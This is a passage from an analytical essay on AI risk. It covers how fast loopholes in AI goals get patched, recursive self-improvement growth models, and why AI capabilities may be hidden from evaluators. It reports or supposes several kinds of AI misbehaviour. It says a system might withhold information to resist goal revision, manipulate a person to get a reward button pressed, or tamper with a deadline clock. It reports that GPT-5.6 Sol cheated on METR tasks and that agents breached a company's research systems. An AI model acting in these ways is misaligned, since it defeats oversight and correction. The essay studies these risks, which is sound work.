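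Organisations must then install the patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's annual survey of security breaches, reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, so the surge can't explain the delay.

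These figures come from different samples, and one is an average and the other a median, so adding them would give a falsely precise total. The figures still suggest that many known flaws stay usable for weeks, even in an industry that patches constantly. More reports of flaws don't help if nobody has time to deal with them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

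### How many loopholes stay open

A simple model relates the speed of searching to the speed of patching. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. If people close every loophole eventually, then on average

open loopholes = loopholes discovered per month × months needed to patch each one.

If the searchers find 2 loopholes a month and each takes 3 months to patch, 6 are open at any time. If AI raises the discovery rate to 20 a month and patching takes as long as before, 60 are open. To keep the number at 6, the revisers would also have to work ten times faster, patching each loophole in about 9 days.

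SecurityWeek reports that in Verizon's survey, the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before, and the median patching time rose by about a third. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly twice as many open flaws. The estimate is inexact because medians don't strictly multiply, but both changes increase the number.

The model's outcome is worse for the revisers if they can handle only a few loopholes at once, because the backlog then keeps growing. If authorities close three loopholes a year while a system finds ten, for example, the backlog grows by seven a year.

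Patches that open new loopholes also add to the revisers' work. If each patch opens half a new loophole on average and searchers find 2 others a month, the revisers have to close 4 a month to keep up, because those 4 patches create another 2. With 3 months per patch, 12 loopholes are open at any time instead of 6. If each patch opens one or more on average, the number of open loopholes grows without limit, however quickly people work. The 1982 Traveller rules would be an example if Lenat was right that the revisions created more loopholes than they removed.

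Preparation can almost eliminate some delays. Software can install its own updates, and stock exchanges set the conditions for a trading halt in advance so that nobody has to decide during a crash. Such measures help most with familiar kinds of failure.

### When revision comes too late

The model assumes that the revisers are still in charge after every exploit. A company can repair its network after a break-in because it still controls the computers, and Germany could ban cum-ex because the banks that took the state's money did not control its parliament. If an exploit makes the AI system dominant, the revisers can no longer patch the loophole.

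Suppose that each newly exploited loophole has a 1% chance of giving a system permanent control, independently of the others. After 72 exploits, the chance that at least one has given it permanent control is about 52%. The system would reach 72 exploits in three years at 2 a month, but in less than four months at 20 a month. Closing each loophole faster after its first use doesn't lower this risk, because the 1% chance comes from the first use. People can lower it only by finding loopholes before the system does or by limiting how much the system could gain from any one of them.

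In reality the chance would vary with the system's capability. A weak system could do little with most loopholes, so people can learn from its exploits with little risk. Relying on this approach gets more dangerous as systems become more capable, even if it has worked every time so far.

A capable system might also interfere with the revision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system which expects its designers to rewrite its goal may withhold information to keep the goal it has. They compare this to renegotiating a contract, in which the old terms determine how much each side can demand for agreeing to new ones. Designers might have to offer a powerful system something in exchange for accepting the change. A system that is uncertain about its true goal may instead welcome correction because it can learn from it, but the results supporting this are mainly theoretical. If the system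 doesn't welcome correction, designers will take longer to discover and diagnose loopholes as it gets better at finding them.

### Whether repeated patching can make a system safe

Patching an AI's goal may work even if some loopholes remain. In a common argument about AI risk, someone proposes a goal that seems safe, a critic finds a way it could end in disaster, the proposer adds a constraint, and the critic finds another way. After a few rounds, people often conclude that constraints are useless. This assumes that each new route to disaster is about as easy for the AI as the last. If the constraints reduce the chance of a successful takeover from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the process is more like debugging, and enough further rounds might make the chance very small.

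The earlier formula can include this effect. Suppose the near copy is worth 9.8 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If other constraints have cut its chance of success to 50%, its expected value is 4.9, so the system chooses the intended action, which is worth 6. The patch has worked even though no rule forbids the near copy.

Some constraints may achieve a lot with few drawbacks. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could use all the resources in the world. If its goal were instead to make at most a million within a year for under $10,000, it would gain much less from a takeover. The time limit also removes the reward for plans that need 20 years of secret preparation. Each constraint has gaps. For instance, the AI could leave behind a dangerous machine that keeps running after the year is over. But a penalty for causing any human death would discourage most plans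 of that sort, and a harmful plan that satisfies all the constraints is much harder to carry out.

The argument depends on the system staying too weak to use the remaining loopholes. Constraints raise the level of ability needed for a takeover, but in a fast takeoff a system could pass that higher level within weeks. AISI's Zero Energy network was already breached sooner than its builders predicted.

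Tight constraints also make an AI less useful. A system that looks only one minute ahead can't plan a railway, and a company that wants long-range planning will be tempted to loosen the limit. Developers must also get the system to adopt the constrained goal and respect its intent, since a system with a deadline might otherwise tamper with the clock. Even then, another developer could build a system without the constraints. Repeated patching can greatly reduce the danger if capability grows slowly and developers accept the restrictions, but nobody has shown that it would keep up with a system whose abilities grew quickly.

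### Rules that cover unforeseen cases

A patch would cover more cases if the system understood the patch's purpose. Imagine a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and when the owner bans that too, it breaks a red one. A child would have understood from the first complaint not to break any vases. Some researchers therefore hope that an AI can learn the general restriction behind many specific patches, and eventually other restrictions that nobody thought to include.

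The robot has to generalise to some extent, since even a ban on breaking white vases must apply in every room and in every light. Learning systems often favour simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. But the simplest pattern can be wrong. If a person shows approval by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may explain the evidence more simply than any account of what the person values. An AI that learned to get the button pressed would have a reason to manipulate the person. A system may also understand a rule's purpose and still ignore it, as tax lawyers often do.

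People rely on the society around them to fill gaps in their agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it. The contract has implied terms, and a worker who ignored them might have to pay for the damage, lose the job, or feel guilty. In an ambiguous case, a court can decide afterwards what the parties could reasonably have expected of each other.

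A broad standard of this kind can cover conduct that no rule lists. In the formula, it penalizes every option that a judge would condemn, so a near copy doesn't escape just because it is new. The cum-ex ruling had a similar effect. The court needed no new law to condemn trades from before the ban, and it ordered the bank M.M. Warburg to repay 176 million euros. But Casi and colleagues record that the ruling came in March 2020, some 18 years after Bloomberg Tax says the schemes began. A standard saves the time it takes to write a new rule, but someone must still notice the conduct and bring the case. It also deters only those who expect that a court could punish them.

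Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that outside penalties are hard to apply to an AI, so they suggest building systems that predict what a community would judge to be wrong and treat such actions as bad in themselves, much as people feel guilt or shame. The designers would not write the community's values into the system, because those values depend too much on context. A robot carrying boxes might be right to break a vase in its path if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, but wrong if the patients thought the vase was sacred. The system would have to learn to judge such situations as a human worker does.

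The same paper reviews economists' work on incentives, which suggests that designers could also weaken the reward. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, if designers weakened an AI's reward for the part of a task they can measure, the AI would gain less by neglecting the rest. But it might then do the measurable part less well, which some developers would be reluctant to accept.

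An AI may find it easier to learn norms than to learn everything that people value. Norms mostly concern what not to do, and children learn many of them, such as not littering and not taking other people's things, without a complete theory of right and wrong. An AI that reliably followed such norms might avoid catastrophe even if it did not share all human values. But if designers fixed the norms permanently, the AI would probably find the nearest unblocked strategy as soon as circumstances changed, so the norms would have to change about as fast as the world does.

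That condition becomes harder to meet if AI speeds up the change. People form norms by living with a new practice, arguing about it and seeing who gets hurt, which can take years. An AI that had learned every existing norm perfectly would still find gaps wherever it could do something people had not yet formed a view on.

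## How fast AI capability could grow once AI does the research

People can keep revising the rules for AI only if they have time to learn from one generation of systems before the next arrives. AI progress could speed up sharply and shorten that time, because AI systems have begun to do the research that improves them.

### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

Bostrom called the effort that goes into improving a system optimisation power, and the difficulty of improving it recalcitrance. His ratio is then

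rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

While people do all the work of improving an AI, optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once the AI does most of this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance (how hard the AI is to improve) then stays constant, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. The doubling time shrinks if recalcitrance falls, and growth slows if recalcitrance rises quickly enough, even though the AI keeps getting smarter.

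The ratio helps people see what they disagree about, but nobody has measured intelligence or recalcitrance in units that could be used to calculate it. Recent estimates therefore use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth from new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. It measures progress by software efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less training compute (the calculation used to train a model) to reach the same ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, so A rose 700-fold.

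A common form of the model is

growth rate of A = k × E^a × A^(−b),

where E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, the same effort produces growth about 29% slower each time the software doubles in efficiency.

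With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down. Other industries, from farming to semiconductors, have followed this pattern and needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. But suppose that AI supplies all the effort and that better software also costs less to run. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

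growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b).

This is the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, and the better algorithms speed up further improvement. Growth accelerates if a is larger than b. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a − b), so each doubling takes 2^−(a − b) times as long as the one before.

### Adding up the doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes 3 months. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last, and the whole endless series adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. With b = 0.3, each takes about 81% as long, and the series adds up to about 16 months. The table compares these cases with one of steady growth and one in which ideas run out too quickly for the loop to sustain itself:

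| a | b | Growth of A in the first year | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 12-fold | 42 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 16-fold | 30 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 23-fold | 22 months | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 103-fold | 14 months | 16 months |

In the first year, it would be hard to tell whether growth would keep accelerating or slow down. The 12-fold and 23-fold cases lead to these opposite outcomes, but after twelve months they differ by less than a factor of two. Published estimates of how fast software improves today vary more than that, from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

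The starting pace matters as much as the exponents. Software that improves 3-fold a year doubles in about seven and a half months, so a first doubling of 3 months assumes that AI has already sped up software progress about two and a half times. If the first doubling took seven and a half months instead, the 45 months would become 113 and the 16 months would become 40.

It is also possible for a to exceed b by too little to matter for a long time. If the difference is only 0.01, the series takes 36 years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy, in which explosive growth may take many decades to appear if the feedback is only just strong enough.

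### Why physical limits end the series early

No real process fits infinitely many doublings into 16 months. In the fastest case in the table, the tenth doubling would take two weeks and the twentieth less than two days. Human and AI researchers both have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and a large training run takes longer than two days. Software also runs out of room to improve. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed.

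These limits restrict how far the growth can go more than they delay its early stages. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first ten doublings in the fastest case would take about 15 months instead of 14. The first twenty, which multiply efficiency a millionfold, would take 25 months instead of 16. A ceiling on efficiency has a similar effect, because growth follows the original curve until it nears the ceiling. Physical limits therefore rule out an infinite explosion, but growth might still become dangerous before they stopped it.

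Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much ten doublings of software efficiency would raise AI capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. In past data, each doubling of training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 points. If a doubling of software efficiency is worth as much, ten doublings would add about 45 points, nearly three times the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the company's later model Claude Opus 4.8. The calculation extends the trend far beyond the data, and no one knows how many points separate current systems from one that could dominate the world.

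### Estimates of how long takeoff would last

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumed that AI's ability rises continuously with training compute and better algorithms. The length of a takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) grows, and on how much more of it is needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do a fifth of them.

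Suppose the gap is a factor of 10,000. Training compute has lately grown 4- to 5-fold a year and software efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, closing the gap would take about three and a half years. AI that speeds up the research would shorten that time, and a wider gap would lengthen it. Davidson forecast about three years. He published his report in June 2023, about 20 months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so he had to guess how much AI would contribute to research.

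A later Forethought paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three loops that could drive the acceleration: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI increasing chip production. The software loop could produce the shortest takeoff because a company can copy a better program onto its existing chips straight away, while the other two loops require new hardware. But the software loop works only if AI supplies much of the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Davidson found, as earlier work on the history of software had, that each advance does not make the next one easy enough to sustain acceleration without help from AI.

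Forecasts vary widely. Forethought suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If "a few" means four, progress would average 25 times its usual pace. The AI Futures Project counts its 18 months from the point when a model has automated machine-learning engineering. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. The paper's many signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

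Forecasters in a pilot study from August 2025 were more doubtful. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked them whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 8%. These answers predate most of the evidence that AI is contributing to AI research. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026), by a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a better than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. That forecast is about when AI could do this, and progress could still be slow afterwards if b is larger than a.

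### The case for an abrupt jump

Yudkowsky expects the process to finish much sooner than these forecasts suggest. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes his 2008 claim that self-improvement past a critical point reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". His comparison with a nuclear reactor fits the growth equation well. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average, and grows if it sets off more than one. AI progress has a similar tipping point where a equals b.

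However, growth accelerates very slowly just past a tipping point, as the 36-year series illustrates, so passing one does not by itself cause a jump. An abrupt takeoff requires the feedback to go from too weak to very strong in a short time, which could plausibly happen in two ways.

One is that AI takes over the last tasks that only people could do. Suppose that AI does part of the research almost instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. The human part then limits how much faster the whole can go:

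| Share of research time automated | Most that research can speed up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising AI's share of the research from zero to 50% doubles the pace, but raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the pace by ten. AI's abilities could therefore improve quite smoothly while the pace of research jumped as that share approached 100%. This would require no new discovery, and there would be warning signs, since a company could hardly miss that AI was doing 90% of its research. But as soon as people stopped being the bottleneck, chips or experiments might limit the pace instead.

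Byrnes expects a different route, through a new kind of AI that would learn more like the human brain and need far less computing power than today's models. Companies already own enormous numbers of chips, bought for less efficient methods. If somebody found the better method, it could run on those chips at a huge scale almost at once, without years of gradual investment. The growth equation could not predict such a jump, because it was fitted to past progress on existing kinds of AI.

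The brain is good evidence that more efficient learning is possible, since people learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. It is much weaker evidence that one discovery would supply most of what is missing, and progress so far has come from many separate improvements. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless describe how ordinary research might lead to Byrnes's scenario. An AI that is good only at raising test scores might, while doing that, discover a way to build AI that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, so that a narrow tool quickly produces much broader ability.

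### Scarce compute

A company that automates its researchers still has a limited number of chips. According to one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If each extra researcher needs chips to test ideas, adding researchers without adding chips may achieve little.

The GovAI paper says that a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. If automation multiplied research labour by 1,000 while compute stayed the same, research wouldn't speed up at all if every experiment needed labour and compute in a fixed proportion. If one could partly replace the other, the gain would depend on how much each contributes. One 2024 estimate put researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research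 is also a third, effort would rise by the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. With a = 0.6, software would improve 10^0.6, or about four, times as fast.

The same assumption could stop the acceleration. If E rises only with the cube root of A, the exponent a − b in the growth equation becomes a/3 − b. With a = 0.6, that is 0.2 − b, which is negative for both values of b used earlier. Instead of running away in 16 or 45 months, growth slows after an initial burst. The severity of the bottleneck depends on whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. It does if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same ability, but perhaps not if useful experiments must grow along with the newest models. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

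Some better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software adds nothing until training compute grows. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have a stronger reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

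AI may also be better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, because the other stage needs as much compute as before. Progress would be rapid for a while, but further improvements to the first stage would then make little difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI makes faster progress on work it can easily check, such as making a program run faster, than on designing a new type of model.

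In practice, the worldwide supply of chips is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year. If AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, although this takes longer than copying software. Public opposition can slow this expansion. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

### Slow experiments

Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, asks how much faster a more intelligent researcher could make discoveries if every experiment took as long as before. In his simulation, an agent picks ideas from a pool and tests them. Some ideas are useful and the rest are noise. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it identifies the best available idea. Otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, the chance that its next test succeeds is

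β + (1 − β) × r.

Luuk compares a regular agent, with β = 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with β = 0.9. If a quarter of ideas are useful, their chances of picking a useful one are 32.5% and 92.5%, so the superintelligent agent finds useful ideas about 2.8 times as fast. If only one idea in a hundred is useful, it finds them about 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare useful ideas become.

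The full simulation supports this. In two scenarios that differ only in the amount of noise, the superintelligent agent finished 1.8 times as fast as the regular agent when there was no noise and 7.5 times as fast when three-quarters of the ideas were useless. Its own time rose only from 12 steps to 13, so the larger speed-up came almost entirely from the regular agent wasting more time. Across all six scenarios, the largest speed-up was 8.9 times.

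Luuk concludes that a large advantage for the superintelligent agent does not necessarily lead to a quick breakthrough. If each test takes a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an agent that always picks the best idea needs 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests are quick. Compulsory approvals also slow the superintelligent agent down. With quick tests, they cut its advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8.

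The limit of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents and is not an estimate of what a real superintelligence could do. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one that picked almost at random, the speed-up reached 82 times. The simulated agent also picks one idea at a time, whereas a company could run thousands of AI researchers at once if it had enough chips. Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves out knowledge gained purely by reasoning and how new discoveries build on earlier ones.

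He also makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be fast and run in parallel. AI research is mostly digital, so his argument applies better to an AI inventing new physical technology than to one improving its own software. Software research is slow mainly because of training runs, so the main limit is again compute.

### Measurements of AI research in 2026

Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about whether AI's growing role in research was a sign that full automation was coming or a mundane extension of existing software tools. Figures published since then have made the mundane view harder to hold, at least for work inside the leading companies. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from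 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the pace of progress than they seem, partly because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If the 26% is a share of the time that the work used to take, automating it could make research at most 1.35 times as fast while people do the rest at their old speed. The speed of the increase is more striking than the level. Another rise of 25 percentage points would only bring research to about twice its old pace, but after a few more such rises, even small increases in automation would speed up research a lot.

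Other measures also suggest gains, but of different sizes. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Staff surveyed for that model's safety report said it made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey from early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

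People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In a METR study published in 2025, AI slowed down experienced programmers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in the title of a post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the fourfold gain were real. More code also doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. Recent models beat people on many well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

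Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra ability from better software.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. Comparing the growth of software efficiency with that of research effort gives an estimate of the first, the return to research (a/b in the growth equation). Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third quantity is about 6.5 on the scale of Epoch's index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

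The real figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. A fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 comes to about 9% a point, and 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and METR's survey results would imply only 2 to 4% a point.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and research effort still grows 3-fold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster without a matching rise in the pace of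 discovery, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from giving almost no help to doing much of the work. The latest points on the index probably had a larger effect than the first ones, and the next may have a larger effect still. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out it becoming self-sustaining in the near future.

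The GovAI paper takes the risk of an intelligence explosion more seriously, citing preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on it, the paper also says that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. The two papers disagree more about how much weight to give this risk, which nobody can yet measure well, than about the mechanism.

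Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. AI research gives quick feedback, unlike negotiating or planning a military campaign, because a program can check whether a new algorithm trains a model with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that runaway growth in the near term is more likely in narrow skills, such as coding, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms, than in broad ability. A system that improved rapidly only in those skills might be very dangerous as a hacker but unable to do everything else a takeover would require. Its progress would also be harder to interpret, because people could not infer its general ability from its best results.

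The companies could settle part of the dispute by publishing figures they already have. Nobody outside them knows how much they spend on running AI researchers compared with experiments and salaries, or what share of their technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these numbers, and the GovAI paper proposes that governments require similar reports and place auditors inside the companies. Without such data, outsiders have to infer from released models how much AI is speeding up its own development, and by the time those models show a faster pace, the companies' internal models may be well ahead.

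## Why a system could look weaker than it is

The transition time starts at the first sign that people could have noticed, so hidden abilities shorten it even if they grow slowly. Suppose a system improves steadily and takes 24 months to go from harmless to unstoppable. People have 18 months to respond if the first sign of danger appears in month 6, but only two if it appears in month 22, and in that case the change looks to them like a sudden jump.

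A system could look weaker than it is because the tests are too easy, because outsiders haven't seen it, because its abilities are dangerous only in combination or in large numbers, or because it hides what it can do.

### Tests that cannot measure high enough

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The method needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and estimating where is mostly guesswork.

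The best models reached that stage in 2026. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person 8 hours or longer. In March METR (2026) acknowledged that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 16 hours to 128 in a year, and METR could not reliably measure the difference with those tasks.

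The uncertainty was especially large for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model often cheated, either by exploiting faults in the tests or by using methods that the task prohibited. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
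| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures understates the ability of a model that could have done the work honestly, while counting them as successes credits it for work it didn't do. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the lowest and highest estimates for Sol. The lowest, 11.3 hours, would put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

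METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend. This is a sensible best guess, but METR can't use the trend to detect a model that has departed from it, which is when people most need a warning.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Its full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working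 week. METR can therefore now measure part of the range that was out of reach in May, but keeping up will take a lot of human time, because someone has to work for a month to provide the timing for a month-long task.

Tests can also make a model look stronger than it is. Unlike much real work, METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models handle much shorter tasks in practice than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

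If Naam is right, people have more time than the charts imply. But the same test might overstate how well a model would do in a messy office job and be too easy to measure its full ability at hacking, where success is easier to check.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that METR learned about during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The first finished training in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. METR published its report on 5 November, at least three months after Anthropic had finished training the first model.

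The lead in ability may be smaller than the delay suggests. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) compared two internal models with public models of the same date. The internal models were 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. However, the same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. A three-month delay hides about 7 points at the recent rate, and twice as many if that rate doubles.

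Counting a company's internal models can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump, at the Mythos models. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR saw scores for three models better than any the public has seen, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

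Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that evaluators' access still depends on company policy, although Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access like an employee's. In METR's report on Sol, OpenAI could likewise have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

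Staff can therefore have much more time than outsiders to respond to a danger. If a company's researchers could notice it in July and everyone else only after a release in November, the government has four months less to act than the company, which has a commercial reason to continue developing the system.

### Abilities that are harmless on their own

A dangerous plan may need several abilities at once, and its chance of success can rise much faster than any one of them. Suppose a plan has five stages, each depending on a different ability. If the system manages each stage 50% of the time, the whole plan works about 3% of the time. At 70% a stage it works about 17% of the time, and at 90% about 59%. Somebody who tested each ability separately would see steady improvement and could underestimate how much the plan's chance of success had risen.

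Models are also much better at some things than others. METR (2026) found similar time horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because it perceived images poorly. One Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Such a weakness can prevent a system from using its strengths. If developers fixed it, the system could suddenly do many things it couldn't do before, even though its strongest abilities had not changed.

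Tests of a single copy also show little about what many copies could do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but a thousand copies could do in an hour what would take one person about six months, and they might also build on one another's results. dprkay links an OpenAI report to a July 2026 breach in which agents used their peers' work to get into the company's own research systems. A test that gave each agent a separate task would not have measured that ability.

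### The treacherous turn

The system does not have to hide anything in any of these cases. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a more dangerous possibility, which he called the treacherous turn.

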